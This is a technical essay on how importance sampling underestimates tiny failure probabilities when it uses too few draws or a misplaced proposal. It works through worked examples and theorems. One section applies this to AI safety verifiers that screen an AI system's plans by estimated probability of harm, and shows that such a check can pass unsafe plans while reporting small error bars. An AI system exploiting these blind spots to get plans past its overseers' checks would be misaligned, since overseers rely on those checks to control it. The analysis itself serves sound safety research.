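# Importance sampling's underestimation of tiny probabilities, and its effect on choosing among AI plans

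## How importance sampling estimates a small probability of harm

Importance sampling estimates an average under one probability distribution from random draws made under another, weighting each draw to correct for the mismatch. Its most common use is estimating very small probabilities. *Rare Event Simulation* (Beck and Zuev, 2015) gives the examples of a bridge or building in an earthquake and an aircraft in turbulence. A sound design almost never fails, so an ordinary simulation almost never shows a failure. To estimate the failure probability, an engineer has to make failures more frequent in the simulation and then use the weights to correct for the change. The method is also used in queueing theory, finance and insurance, and *Curse of Dimensionality in Rare-Event Simulation* (Bai, Dieker and Lam, 2023) points to newer uses in testing the safety of intelligent systems.

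The estimate is correct on average, but with too few draws, most runs give an estimate below the true probability, sometimes far below it. This matters if someone uses the estimate to decide whether an AI system's plan is safe enough to carry out, and it matters more if they pick the plan with the lowest estimate out of many.

### Why plain simulation is slow

The probability of failure, p, is defined over a distribution of situations called the *true distribution*. For a bridge, it consists of the earthquakes the bridge may experience, in the proportions in which they will occur. Plain simulation, or Monte Carlo simulation, draws n situations from the true distribution, runs the model on each, and estimates p as the fraction that fail.

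If p is one in a million, a few thousand draws will nearly always contain no failures. The chance that n independent draws all miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. At n = 1/p this chance is still about 37%, and bringing it down to 5% takes about 3/p draws. Plain simulation therefore needs on the order of 1/p draws just to see one failure. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) applies the same formula to AI systems that play games using a simulator written by a language model. If a rule comes up with probability r per game, a check of n random play-throughs misses it with probability (1 − r)ⁿ.

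Measuring p takes more draws. The standard deviation of the reported fraction is √(p(1 − p)/n). An error of 0.001 is excellent if p is 0.3 but far too large if p is a millionth, so the useful measure is the *relative error*, the standard deviation of the estimate divided by the true probability. For plain simulation this is about 1/√(np), so a relative error of δ requires n = 1/(pδ²) draws, as Beck and Zuev show. According to *Importance Sampling for Rare Events*, a tutorial for the scientific software library PyApprox, a relative error of 10% takes 100/p draws, which is 100,000 for an event of one in a thousand and 100 million for one in a million. Each draw may itself be a simulation that takes a lot of computation.

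The accuracy of plain simulation depends only on p and n, no matter how many dimensions the space has or how the failures are scattered through it. Importance sampling lacks this advantage, because its accuracy also depends on where the failures lie.

### The estimator

Importance sampling draws from a *proposal distribution*, which the analyst chooses so that failures are common. Let π(x) be the probability (or probability density) of situation x under the true distribution and q(x) its probability under the proposal. The *weight*, or likelihood ratio, of a draw is

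w(x) = π(x) / q(x).

A draw that the proposal makes a hundred times too often has a weight of 0.01. Let F(x) be 1 if situation x ends in failure and 0 if it does not. The estimate from n draws x₁, …, xₙ is the average of failure indicator times weight:

p̂ = (1/n) · [F(x₁)w(x₁) + … + F(xₙ)w(xₙ)], with every xᵢ drawn from q.

This estimate is *unbiased*, meaning correct on average over all the runs that could have been made. The proof takes two lines. The mean contribution of one draw is

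Σ q(x) · F(x) · π(x)/q(x)
= Σ π(x) · F(x) = p,

where the sum runs over all situations (for continuous quantities, read an integral). An average of n such contributions has the same mean.

The q(x) cancels, so the result holds for any proposal q that is above zero wherever a failure can happen under the true distribution. If a proposal gives some failures a probability of exactly zero, the sum leaves them out, and the estimate is too low on average by exactly their share of p. If it instead gives them a probability of one in a trillion, the estimate is correct on average, but no practical number of samples would distinguish this case from the first.

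The relative error depends on the choice of proposal. Bai and colleagues remark that it is easy to get an unbiased estimate but hard to get one with low variance. (They define relative error for a single draw. Here it means the relative error of the whole estimate, which is their figure divided by √n.) The best possible proposal is the true distribution restricted to the failures. Every draw is then a failure with a weight of exactly p, so a single draw gives the answer with no error. Nobody can use this proposal, because writing it down requires already knowing p, but it shows that a proposal should aim to produce failures whose weights are all about the same size.

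A PyApprox tutorial gives a one-dimensional example. Let x follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let failure mean x > 2. The true probability of failure is 2.3%. In the tutorial's run, only one of 120 plain draws exceeded 2, giving an estimate of 0.8%. The tutorial then draws from a proposal centred at 2.5 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and 73% of draws are failures. A draw at 2 has a weight of about 0.13, a draw at 3 about 0.011, and a draw at 4 about 0.0016, so failures just past the threshold count most, and most real failures would lie there.

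Now suppose an eager analyst pushes further and centres the proposal at 6, with a standard deviation of 1. Practically every draw is a failure. The relative error can be worked out exactly in all three cases:

| Draws come from | Share of draws that fail | Draws needed for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| The true distribution (plain simulation) | 2.3% | about 4,300 |
| Normal centred at 2.5, standard deviation 0.8 | 73% | about 180 |
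| Normal centred at 6, standard deviation 1 | 99.997% | about 520,000 |

The well-placed proposal cuts the work by a factor of more than 20, while the third proposal, which overshoots, multiplies it by 120. Seeing many failures is evidently no sign that the estimate is good, since almost every sample from the third proposal is a failure, but of an extreme kind that hardly ever occurs.

Placing the proposal well also gets harder as the number of uncertain quantities grows. Bai and colleagues study an example in which a failure happens only when d independent normal quantities all exceed a limit. The usual method centres the proposal on the most probable failure point, where every quantity is exactly at its limit. Each quantity then exceeds its limit in half the draws, so all of them exceed their limits together in a fraction 2⁻ᵈ of the draws. With 20 quantities, that is about one draw in a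 million. For any fixed d, this proposal still meets the field's usual standard of efficiency, which concerns only how fast the relative error grows as the event becomes rarer.

### Right on average and usually right

An unbiased estimate is correct on average, but most individual estimates can still be too low. Suppose each draw in a lottery contributes 0.01 with a chance of 1 in 10,000, and otherwise nothing. The mean contribution is 0.01 × 1/10,000, or one in a million. If we average 1,000 draws, there is about a 90% chance that every draw contributes nothing and the estimate is zero.

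The chance of no win in 1,000 draws is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 90.5%, so about nine runs in ten give an estimate of zero, which understates the probability of harm. About 9% of runs have one win and give an estimate of 0.01/1,000, or one in 100,000, which is ten times too high. The remaining 0.5% give at least twice that estimate. No run can give the true probability of one in a million, because every estimate is a multiple of one in 100,000. Yet the average over all runs is exactly one in a million.

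In importance sampling, the winning ticket is a *failure mode*, one of several separate ways the failure can occur. The proposal reaches it once in 10,000 draws, and each such draw has a weight of 0.01. A mode that a typical run never reaches is a *missed mode*. An estimate of zero might make someone suspicious, but a real run would seldom produce one. Suppose the proposal finds a second mode in half its draws, and that mode has a true probability of one in a hundred million. Nine runs in ten then miss the first mode but contain hundreds of failures from the second. They give an estimate of roughly one in a hundred million, which is about a hundred times too low.

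The median, the middle result when all runs are ranked, describes most runs better than the mean does. We call it the *typical value*. In the lottery with 1,000 draws, the typical value is zero and the mean is one in a million. They differ because the estimate cannot go below zero but can go far above p. A few huge results pull the mean up, and no result can be low enough to balance them, so most results lie below the mean. Such a distribution is "right-skewed", meaning that it has a long tail on the high side.

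Two standard inequalities limit how lopsided the estimates can be. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative estimate with mean p has at most a 1/k chance of being k times p or more. An estimate at least ten times too high can therefore occur in at most 10% of runs, and in the lottery it occurs in 9.5%. There is no matching limit for estimates ten times too low, which can occur in almost every run. The second inequality is that the median always lies within one standard deviation of the mean. If the relative error is 10%, the median estimate is within 10% of the truth, and underestimation is no longer a concern. In the lottery with 1,000 draws, the relative error is 316%, so the inequality allows a median of zero.

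The median of a right-skewed quantity is usually, but not always, below its mean. With 7,000 tickets in the same lottery, the chance of no win is just under a half, so the median run has one win and gives an estimate of 1.4 in a million, somewhat above the true probability. The median is most reliably below the mean when the skew is extreme, and the weights in importance sampling often make it so.

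Weights are *heavy-tailed* when very large values, though rare, are common enough to make up much of the average. The proposal centred at 6 has heavy-tailed weights, given by w(x) = e^(18 − 6x). A draw at 6 has a weight of about 15 billionths, a draw at 3 has a weight of 1, and a draw at 2 has a weight of about 400. The logarithm of the weight is normally distributed with standard deviation σ = 6, so the mean weight is e^(σ²/2), or about 66 million, times the median.

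About 94% of the true failure probability lies between 2 and 3, but only about 13 in 10,000 draws from the proposal fall there. With 500 draws per run, 52% of runs have no draws in that range. Their estimates average about one seventeenth of the true value, even though practically all of their draws are failures. Taking more draws eventually corrects this, because averaging evens out the skew, but the number needed depends on the proposal and can be enormous.

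### Where AI plans come in

The best-known proposal for screening AI systems by a calculated probability of harm is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). It describes three parts: a world model, which predicts what an AI system's outputs would do to the world; a safety specification, which defines mathematically which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which checks the system against the specification inside the world model. In the formal version, the verifier computes or estimates a number between 0 and 1, and the system qualifies if that number falls in a permitted range. Applied to plans, this gives *screening*: the verifier passes a plan if its estimated probability of harm is under a limit. The verifier need not use importance sampling, and Dalrymple and colleagues prefer stronger methods. They rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee,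 to level 10, a proof short enough for people to check. Importance sampling belongs roughly at level 6, which covers methods that are sure to be right only in the limit of endless computation. For strong guarantees they ask for level 8 or above, meaning a known margin of error after a finite time, a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, or a proof. Where no proof is available, they accept an estimated upper bound as a fallback.

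The British research agency ARIA funds work of this kind through a programme called Safeguarded AI, to which ARIA's *Funded projects* assigns £59 million, but the programme has moved away from screening. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that it dropped its plan to develop specialised AI because general models were gaining the same abilities anyway, and chose to broaden its toolkit for mathematical verification instead. In May 2026 its director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that it had also changed course because timely international agreement on verified "gatekeepers" for powerful AI had become less likely. The programme's first field of application is cybersecurity, and its specifications may still be upper bounds on the probability of harm. Other researchers still propose screening. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) proposes declining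 any action whose probability of harm is too high, and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, design a guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm too far above those of staying silent. The prediction can come straight from a neural network or from averaging over a small set of sampled explanations. Their safety theorem covers predictors that underestimate harm in a coordinated way, but not honest mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power, such as an estimate that is too low because it rests on too few draws.

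## Theorems on how many draws are needed and what fewer return

How many draws count as too few depends on how badly the proposal matches the failures that really occur. The standard measure of this mismatch is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. Let π_F be the ideal proposal, the true distribution restricted to failures, so that π_F(x) = F(x)π(x)/p. The divergence of the actual proposal q from it is

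D = Σ π_F(x) · log[π_F(x)/q(x)],

with natural logarithms. It averages the logarithm of the ratio over failures in the proportions in which they really occur. D is zero if the proposal is ideal and positive otherwise.

For any failure x, the ratio π_F(x)/q(x) equals w(x)/p, the weight as a multiple of the true probability. We call this ratio the *relative weight*, R(x). The ideal proposal would produce a failure with a relative weight of 1,000 a thousand times as often as the actual proposal does. The estimate divided by the truth, p̂/p, is the average of R over the draws, with harmless draws counting as zero, and its expected value is exactly 1. The number exp(D) is the geometric mean of R over real failures, so it describes the relative weight of a typical one.

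### The threshold

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, proved that about exp(D) draws are necessary and sufficient for p̂/p to be close to 1, provided that log R does not vary too much from one real failure to another. In the one-dimensional example where failure means x > 2, exp(D) is 44 for plain simulation, 2.2 for the proposal centred at 2.5, and about 1,900 for the proposal that overshoots to 6. Reaching a 10% relative error took 4,300, 180 and 520,000 draws respectively. These numbers are much larger because exp(D) is only the point where estimates start to have the right size, and precision takes many more draws.

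The theorem has two halves. Let t be any positive number, and let Pr_F denote a probability over real failures.

- With n = exp(D + t) draws, the average of |p̂/p − 1| is at most e^(−t/4) + 2√Pr_F(log R > D + t/2).
- With n = exp(D − t) draws, the chance that p̂/p reaches 1 − δ is at most e^(−t/2) + Pr_F(log R ≤ D − t/2)/(1 − δ), for any δ between 0 and 1.

The second half explains why short runs give low estimates. Let the cap on the relative weight be c = exp(D − t/2). Relative weights average 1 over the draws, so by Markov's inequality a draw exceeds the cap with probability at most 1/c. Among n = exp(D − t) draws, the chance that any exceeds it is at most n/c = e^(−t/2), so in most runs no draw exceeds the cap.

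Because q(x)w(x) = π(x), draws below the cap contribute, on average, exactly the share of p that comes from failures with relative weights below the cap. If nearly all real failures have relative weights around exp(D), that share is tiny. Applying Markov's inequality again shows that these draws rarely bring the estimate up to a fraction 1 − δ of p. Setting 1 − δ to one tenth gives a bound on the chance that a run's estimate reaches even a tenth of p.

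The first half uses a higher cap, exp(D + t/2). Failures above it account for little of p, so leaving them out adds little error. Those below it have bounded relative weights, and the standard deviation of their average is at most e^(−t/4). Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, point out that the square root is unnecessary when estimating a probability. They also conclude from the second half that importance sampling with too few draws systematically underestimates the probability, because the weights that account for most of it have not yet been drawn.

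Plain simulation is a good test of how tight these bounds are. Every failure has relative weight 1/p, so log R does not vary, D = log(1/p), and the threshold is 1/p draws. With 0.01/p draws, the theorem limits the chance of getting anywhere near p to at most 10%, and the actual chance of getting any failure is about 1%. With 100/p draws, it bounds the average error at 32%, while the actual relative error is 10%. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn that they did not try to find the best constants. They wanted to locate the threshold, and they did so on a logarithmic scale. If the logarithm of the relative weight has standard deviation s among real failures, the threshold is blurred by a factor of about e^s in each direction. For the proposal centred at 6, s is 2.0, so this factor is about 7.6.

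Chatterjee and Diaconis give a numerical example that needs correcting. A fair coin is tossed 100 times, and failure means at least 90 heads. The proposal is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. They give the failure probability as about 10⁻⁴⁵, so that plain simulation would take about 10⁴⁵ draws, and they put the threshold for importance sampling at about 10²⁸. Both figures are wrong because a step in the accompanying proof inverts Stirling's approximation. The failure probability must exceed 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰, which is the probability of 100 heads alone. Direct calculation gives 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, so plain simulation takes about 6.5 × 10¹⁶ draws, while the importance sampling threshold, exp(D), is only 5.2. Importance sampling is therefore practical here, although the published figures made it look impractical. With the formula corrected, the threshold grows only like the square root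 of the number of tosses, reaching about 50 at 10,000 tosses. The theorem does not depend on the example.

### What a short run adds up to

An estimate can recover slowly when the weights are heavy-tailed. Suppose every draw is a failure and log R is normally distributed over the draws with a standard deviation of 4. For R to average 1, log R must have a mean of −8. Reweighting raises that mean by the variance, 16, so log R has a mean of +8 among real failures, with the same standard deviation. D is therefore 8, and exp(D) is about 3,000. The relative weight is about 1/3,000 for a typical draw and about 3,000 for a typical real failure.

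A heuristic from Chatterjee and Diaconis turns this into a rough forecast. The largest relative weight R among n draws is usually close to the value a that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/n. On average, draws with R below a contribute the share of p that comes from failures with R below a. With these lognormal weights, that share is Φ(z − 4), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 1/n.

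| Draws | Typical largest relative weight | Approximate share of the truth supplied by weights below it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.7 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 78 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 970 | 39% |
| 100,000 | 8,600 | 60% |
| 1,000,000 | 61,000 | 77% |
| 100,000,000 | 1.9 million | 95% |

These shares are approximations, and they probably understate the typical value somewhat, because about 63% of runs contain at least one draw above the typical maximum. Any such draw adds at least 2 to 10 percentage points, depending on n. For the shortest runs, those of 100 draws, the theorem's two-step argument with the best choice of cap proves that more than half give an estimate below half the true value.

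With a standard deviation of 4 in the logarithm, the threshold at 3,000 draws is blurred by a factor of about 55 in each direction, so the estimate climbs gradually over several powers of ten. At 3,000 draws the approximate share is 27%. Judging by the variance requires far more draws, about 8.9 million for a relative error of 100% and about 890 million for 10%, because the variance depends on extreme weights that hardly any run contains.

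### The exact condition

The theorem leaves open how accurate the estimate is when the number of draws is close to exp(D). Beh, Flayac and colleagues settled this in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (November 2026). They consider a sequence of problems in which the dimension, the failure event, the true distribution, the proposal and the number of draws may all change. Let Y be a real failure, drawn from π_F. Then p̂/p converges to 1 if and only if R(Y)/n converges to 0 in probability.

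A single draw of Y would add a fraction R(Y)/n of the true probability to the estimate. The condition therefore requires that hardly any real failure could noticeably change the estimate if drawn once. In the lognormal example with a million draws, failures that would each add more than a tenth of the true probability to the estimate still account for 19% of that probability. With 100 million draws, such failures account for 2%.

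For the proof, write p̂/p as a sum of n independent terms R(xᵢ)/n, each with mean 1/n. A classical theorem on such sums gives three requirements for the total to settle at 1. Choose a small size ε and discard all terms above it. The means of what remains must still add up to 1, the variances must add up to almost nothing, and the chance that any term exceeds ε must vanish. All three concern draws from the proposal, and reweighting turns each one into a statement about a single real failure:

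- The remaining means add up to the probability that R(Y)/n is below ε.
- The variances add up to no more than the average of R(Y)/n with values above ε set to zero.
- The expected number of terms above ε is at most 1/ε times the probability that R(Y)/n exceeds ε.

If R(Y)/n converges to 0, all three requirements hold. If it does not, the first one fails.

The condition shows when any fixed multiple of exp(D) draws, however large, is too few. Suppose that among real failures log R varies on a scale L and has no upper limit on that scale, and that L grows along the sequence, though more slowly than D. The estimate then converges only if n exceeds exp(D) by a factor e^t, with t growing faster than L.

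### Many failures and a wrong estimate

In plain simulation, an expected number of failures that grows without limit guarantees convergence. Beh and colleagues prove that importance sampling offers no such guarantee. Let s now be the share of draws that fail. D then splits into two parts, which gives

exp(D) = (1/s) · exp(D′),

where D′ is the divergence of the failures that the proposal produces from the failures that really occur. The first factor is the cost of finding failures at all, and the second is the cost of finding the wrong kind. D′ cannot be negative, so s is at least exp(−D), and a run of exp(D + t) draws contains at least e^t failures on average. If t grows without limit but more slowly than L, so does the number of failures, and yet the estimate does not converge to the truth.

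Lognormal weights are an example. Suppose the standard deviation σ of log R grows and each run takes exp(D) = e^(σ²/2) draws. Every draw is a failure, so the number of observed failures grows without limit. But half of the true probability belongs to failures with relative weights above exp(D), and a typical run contains none of them. The estimate therefore converges to half the true probability. Taking ten or a thousand times as many draws does not change the limit.

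The split also shows why the proposal centred at 6 did badly in the one-dimensional example. Its 1/s is practically 1, so the whole factor of 1,900 comes from producing the wrong failures. Plain simulation produces exactly the right kind of failures, and its factor of 44 comes entirely from how rarely they occur. Counting failures in a run measures s but gives no information about D′.

### When a good proposal removes the problem

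The threshold can stay low even when failures are very rare. Beh and colleagues work through the case where failure means that a weighted sum of independent standard normal quantities exceeds a limit α, with the weights scaled so that the sum is also standard normal. The failures are then all the points on one side of a hyperplane. Among all normal proposals, the one that minimises D has the same mean and covariance as the real failures. As α grows and p shrinks towards zero, its D approaches ½ log(2π/e), or about 0.42, so the threshold exp(D) approaches about 1.5, whatever the dimension. The estimate then converges as long as the number of draws keeps growing, however slowly, while plain simulation needs many times 1/p draws.

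This works only if the proposal shifts the mean in the right direction. Suppose the failure probability is one in a million and the proposal shifts the mean but keeps the original spread. If the direction is wrong by an angle φ and the shift has the best possible length for that direction, then by their formula exp(D) rises by a factor of exp(½m² sin²φ), where m is the mean of the sum among real failures, here 4.95. An error of 30 degrees multiplies exp(D) by 21, and an error of 45 degrees multiplies it by about 460. If the error does not shrink as failures become rarer, D grows without limit. In practice an analyst has to estimate the direction from earlier draws.

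In October 2026, Li and colleagues studied what happens when the boundary is curved. They start from the usual method, which shifts the proposal to the most probable failure point. This method passes the field's standard test of efficiency, but its relative error and exp(D) still grow slowly as failures become rarer. For a flat boundary α standard deviations away, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.92α draws, which is about 5 for a probability of one in a million and about 20 for 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The number of draws needed to bring the relative error down to 100% grows at the same rate. For a flat boundary, exp(D) is 2/e, or 74%, of that number, and curvature widens the gap between the two.

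Li and colleagues then design a proposal that imitates the shape of the failure region near its most probable point. It follows the true distribution's exponential decline beyond the boundary, adjusts for the boundary's curvature, and places a small share of the draws on the near side in case the curved approximation misses failures there. The proposal's exp(D) tends to 1 as failures become rarer. They tested it on a wave equation driven by 2,000 random inputs, where failure means an exceptionally high wave. At a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵⁴, the median sample relative error of 10,000 draws was 14% for the simple shift and 0.8% for the new proposal.

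These gains depend on a single most probable failure point dominating all others. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to verify in high dimensions and that, when no single point dominates, the simple shift can have a larger variance than plain simulation. In the wave example, searches from different starting points found other local candidates, all less probable than the one the method used.

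### Infinite variance and a finite threshold

A proposal can have a finite divergence D but an infinite variance. Li and colleagues give an example in which the true distribution is the standard normal, failure means x ≥ z, and the proposal is a normal distribution with the same centre but half the variance. The relative weight grows like e^(x²/2), which exactly cancels the decline of the true density in the second moment. The integrand is therefore constant out to infinity, and the variance is infinite for any number of draws. D remains finite because it averages the logarithm of the weight, which grows only like x²/2. With z = 2, exp(D) is about 550.

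An estimate can therefore be close to the true value after a reasonable number of draws, even if its variance is infinite. The average squared error is infinite because of extreme draws that almost no run contains. Still, the narrow proposal deserves its bad reputation, because its threshold is 550 draws, compared with 44 for plain simulation.

The same disagreement affects the best normal proposal for a flat boundary. Beh and colleagues show that its relative weights have finite moments only up to an order that shrinks towards zero as failures become rarer, so its variance is infinite even though exp(D) is only about 1.5. This happens because failures thin out exponentially behind the boundary, and a normal distribution narrow enough to fit them thins out too fast. They conjecture that plain simulation may converge faster than this proposal once there are enough draws for both to work. A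 low threshold therefore suggests that a moderate number of draws will give an estimate of about the right size, but it doesn't show that more draws will improve the estimate at the usual rate.

### The smaller event that a short run measures

The results so far show that short runs underestimate the probability of failure, but give less information about by how much. Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, quantify the underestimate for a standard problem, in work that goes back to Choi's 2014 dissertation. In this problem, failure means that the average of k independent random quantities, each with mean zero, is at least a. As k grows, the probability of failure falls roughly like e^(−kI(a)), where the *rate function* I measures how quickly large averages become improbable. For standard normal quantities, I(a) = a²/2.

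Choi and Glynn let the number of draws grow exponentially as well, n = e^(rk), so that r represents the computing budget. Each draw is a set of k quantities. Their simplest proposals use *exponential tilting*, which multiplies the density of each quantity by e^(θx) and rescales it. For standard normal quantities, this just moves the mean from 0 to θ.

Under such a proposal, the average lands near x with a probability of about e^(−k(x − θ)²/2). A run of e^(rk) draws therefore contains averages near x only if (x − θ)²/2 is below r, which means x lies within √(2r) of θ. Failures within this distance are reachable. By Choi and Glynn's theorem, the estimate converges to the probability of the reachable failures alone. As r grows, more failures become reachable, so the estimate can only rise, and it reaches the true probability once the most probable failures, those just past a, are reachable.

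The estimate from a short run depends on whether the proposal falls short of the limit a or overshoots it. If θ is below a, the proposal is *under-tilted*, and the failures nearest to it, those just past a, are also the most probable. The run contains no failures when r is below (a − θ)²/2, so the estimate is zero. As soon as r exceeds that value, the estimate has the right exponential rate, because the most probable failures appear first.

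If θ is above a, the proposal is *over-tilted*. Failures appear from the first draw, but they cluster around θ and are too extreme. The least extreme failures the draws reach are near θ − √(2r). As long as this is above a, the estimate behaves like e^(−k(θ − √(2r))²/2), which is smaller than p by a factor exponential in k. As r increases, this point moves down towards a and the estimate rises, reaching the right rate when r = (θ − a)²/2.

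The mean of 100 independent standard normal quantities exceeds a limit of 0.8 with true probability 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. The proposals below are centered at 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2.

| Mean of each quantity under the proposal | Share of draws that fail | Typical estimate from 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (under-tilted) | 0.003% | zero |
| 0.8 (at the limit) | 50% | within about 10% of the truth |
| 1.2 (over-tilted) | 99.997% | a few hundred times too low |

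With only 100 draws, the over-tilted proposal typically gives an estimate on the order of 100,000 times too low. Under-tilting and over-tilting by the same amount require numbers of draws that grow at the same exponential rate, but the problem is easier to see when under-tilting, because 97% of runs of 1,000 draws contain no failure. An over-tilted run of that size returns about a thousand failures and a positive estimate, so the failure count gives no sign of a problem.

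The theorem describes only the exponential rate, (1/k) log p̂. An estimate that is off by a factor of 10, or of k, still has the right rate in the limit. For the over-tilted proposal in the table, the rate calculation gives a threshold of e⁸, or about 3,000 draws, while the exact exp(D) is about 14,000. The theorem predicts the direction and rough scale of the error, but it is not precise enough to correct an estimate.

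Choi and Glynn checked the pattern by simulation, with standard normal quantities, a limit of 0.8 and several tilts. They multiplied the exponent of the theoretical budget by a factor c and increased c step by step. The estimates stabilised around c = 1. Below that, the under-tilted runs at first contained no failures, while the over-tilted runs contained failures early but gave estimates that were too low. In a second simulation, the quantities followed an exponential distribution with mean 1, and failure meant an average above 1.3. Two proposals, one exponential and one normal, both had a mean of exactly 1.3. With the same number of draws, the normal one gave much lower estimates. The right mean is not sufficient because a general version of the theorem measures reachability by the divergence from the whole proposal, not just from its mean.

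They also treat an event with two failure modes, in which the average of standard normal quantities either exceeds 1 or falls below −1.2. A proposal centred at 1 almost never produces draws in the lower mode. As r grows, the error first shrinks, then levels off because the lower mode is missing, and falls again only when r exceeds 2.42, enough for draws to reach that mode. With 20 quantities, the lower mode accounts for about 1% of all failures, so missing it makes the estimate only about 1% too low. If the analyst had instead found only the lower mode and centred the proposal at −1.2, the typical estimate would be about 1% of the truth, and correcting it would take more than 10²¹ draws. Missing a mode lowers the estimate by that mode's share of the true probability, and that share cannot be measured from a run that contains no draws from the mode.

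### The threshold is unknown in practice

Every condition in this section is stated in terms of the real failures' weights, their mean and covariance, or their most probable point. To compute D, an analyst has to know p and how it is distributed over the failure region, but people use importance sampling when they don't know these things. Chatterjee and Diaconis acknowledge this and describe their theory as "possibly not very useful from a practical point of view". They expect that estimating D from the draws would not help either, because the estimate depends on the same weights that a short run lacks.

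The share of draws that fail gives a lower limit on exp(D), which is at least 1/s, but no upper limit. The earlier proposal finds a minor failure mode in half its draws and the main mode, which is a hundred times more probable, once in 10,000. Its real exp(D) is about 8,700. A typical run of 1,000 draws misses the main mode, so every failure in it has the same weight. An analyst who computes D from such a run, using the run's own estimate in place of p, gets a threshold of 2 draws.

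## Why the sample variance and other checks can look good when the estimate is wrong

An analyst who cannot compute the threshold usually judges a run by the spread of its own draws. The standard error of the estimate is the sample standard deviation of the contributions F(x)w(x), divided by √n. Dividing the standard error by the estimate gives the *sample relative error*, which uses the run's own estimates in place of the true mean and variance. The sample relative error can be small even when the estimate is far too low, as an example with an exact answer shows.

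### A 2% error bar on an estimate eight times too low

Let X be a standard normal quantity, and let failure mean that X is above 4 or below −3.5. The upper mode has a probability of 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ and the lower mode 2.33 × 10⁻⁴. The true failure probability is therefore 2.64 × 10⁻⁴, and the lower mode accounts for 88% of it. Suppose the analyst's search for failures turned up only the upper mode, so the analyst chooses a normal proposal with mean 4 and standard deviation 1. The weight of a draw is then

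w(x) = e^(8 − 4x),

which is 0.00034 at 4 and about 3.6 billion at −3.5.

A draw reaches the lower mode only if it lands at least 7.5 standard deviations below the proposal's centre, which has a probability of 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁴. A run of 10,000 draws has about a 3 in 10 billion chance of containing at least one such draw. All other runs average contributions from the upper mode alone, so they give an estimate close to 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, about an eighth of the true value.

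The error bar depends on the average of w² over the draws that fail. Since q(x)w(x)² = π(x)w(x), and here π(x)w(x) equals e¹⁶ times the density of a normal quantity with mean −4, each mode's share of this average is easy to compute:

- The upper mode contributes e¹⁶ × P(Z > 8), where Z is standard normal. This is 5.5 × 10⁻⁹, or 5.51 times the square of the mode's probability.
- The lower mode contributes e¹⁶ × P(Z < 0.5), which is 6.1 million.

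A typical run contains samples from only the upper mode. Their contributions have a variance of 5.51 − 1 = 4.51 times the squared mean, so their standard deviation is 2.12 times the mean. Dividing by √10,000 gives a sample relative error of 2.1%. The analyst reports 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ with that error, but the true probability is about 346 standard errors higher.

The true variance includes the lower mode. A single contribution has a standard deviation of about 2,500, and the average of 10,000 contributions has a standard deviation of about 25, although the probability being estimated cannot exceed 1. The true relative error is about 9.4 million percent. Reducing it to 10% would take about 9 × 10¹⁵ draws, compared with 380,000 for plain simulation.

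The estimate is still unbiased. A draw from the lower mode has an average weight of 7.3 billion, so the rare run that contains one gives an estimated probability of several hundred thousand. Such runs occur three times in 10 billion and supply the missing 88% of the average.

A proposal that draws half its samples around 4 and half around −3.5 solves the problem. With 10,000 draws, its estimate is close to the truth, with a relative error of 2.6%. Its error bar is slightly larger than the wrong run's, so an analyst who compared the two runs by their error bars would prefer the wrong one.

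If the search had found only the lower mode, the typical error would have been much smaller. A proposal centred at −3.5 typically gives an estimate 12% too low, with a sample relative error of 2.0%, but its true relative error is still about 960,000%. So even if the analyst knew the true variance, it would be a poor guide to how far off a typical run is.

### The general result and the earlier counterexamples

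Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, a paper on safety-testing systems such as self-driving cars, prove that this happens for a whole family of such problems. Failure means X ≥ γ or X ≤ −cγ, where c is between 0 and 3, and the proposal is normal with mean γ and standard deviation 1. The example above has γ = 4 and c = 0.875. Let γ grow, so that failures become rarer, while the number of draws n grows only like a power of γ. Their theorem has two parts:

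- The true relative error grows exponentially in γ.
- The estimate settles on the probability of the upper mode alone. The chance that it differs from that probability by more than a fraction ε is of order γ/(nε²), and with overwhelming probability the sample relative error grows no faster than a power of γ.

The proof of the second part adds two small probabilities. One is the chance that at least one draw lands in the lower mode, which shrinks exponentially. The other is the chance that the upper-mode contributions stray from their own mean, which Chebyshev's inequality bounds using the variance of that mode alone.

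The theorem's bound on the sample relative error is less informative than it looks, because it holds for any set of non-negative contributions. The sum of their squares cannot exceed the square of their sum, so no run with at least one failure can have a sample relative error above 100%. It is more informative that a typical run reproduces the figures for the upper mode alone. For that mode, the ratio of the mean square to the squared mean grows only like 1.25γ, so the error bar stays small even for very rare failures.

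The size of the error depends on c. When c is below 1, the missed mode is the more probable one, and the estimate falls to a vanishing fraction of the true probability. When c is between 1 and 3, the missed mode is the rarer one and its share of the probability vanishes, so the estimate is nearly right even though its true variance explodes. When c is above 3, the missed mode is too rare to affect even the variance.

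Simulation researchers knew about such cases long before. The usual recipe, aiming the proposal at the most probable failures, comes from large deviations theory. In *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, Glasserman and Wang (1997) constructed problems in which this recipe provably performs badly. In some, the variance falls more slowly than that of plain simulation as the event becomes rarer. In others, it rises or is infinite. The two-sided normal family is among those with rising variance. With c = 0.875, the variance of one contribution goes from about 33 at γ = 2 to 6.1 million at γ = 4. According to *On asymptotically efficient simulation of large deviation probabilities*, the counterexamples are variations on two textbook problems, one about a random process crossing a level and the other about large values of a sum.

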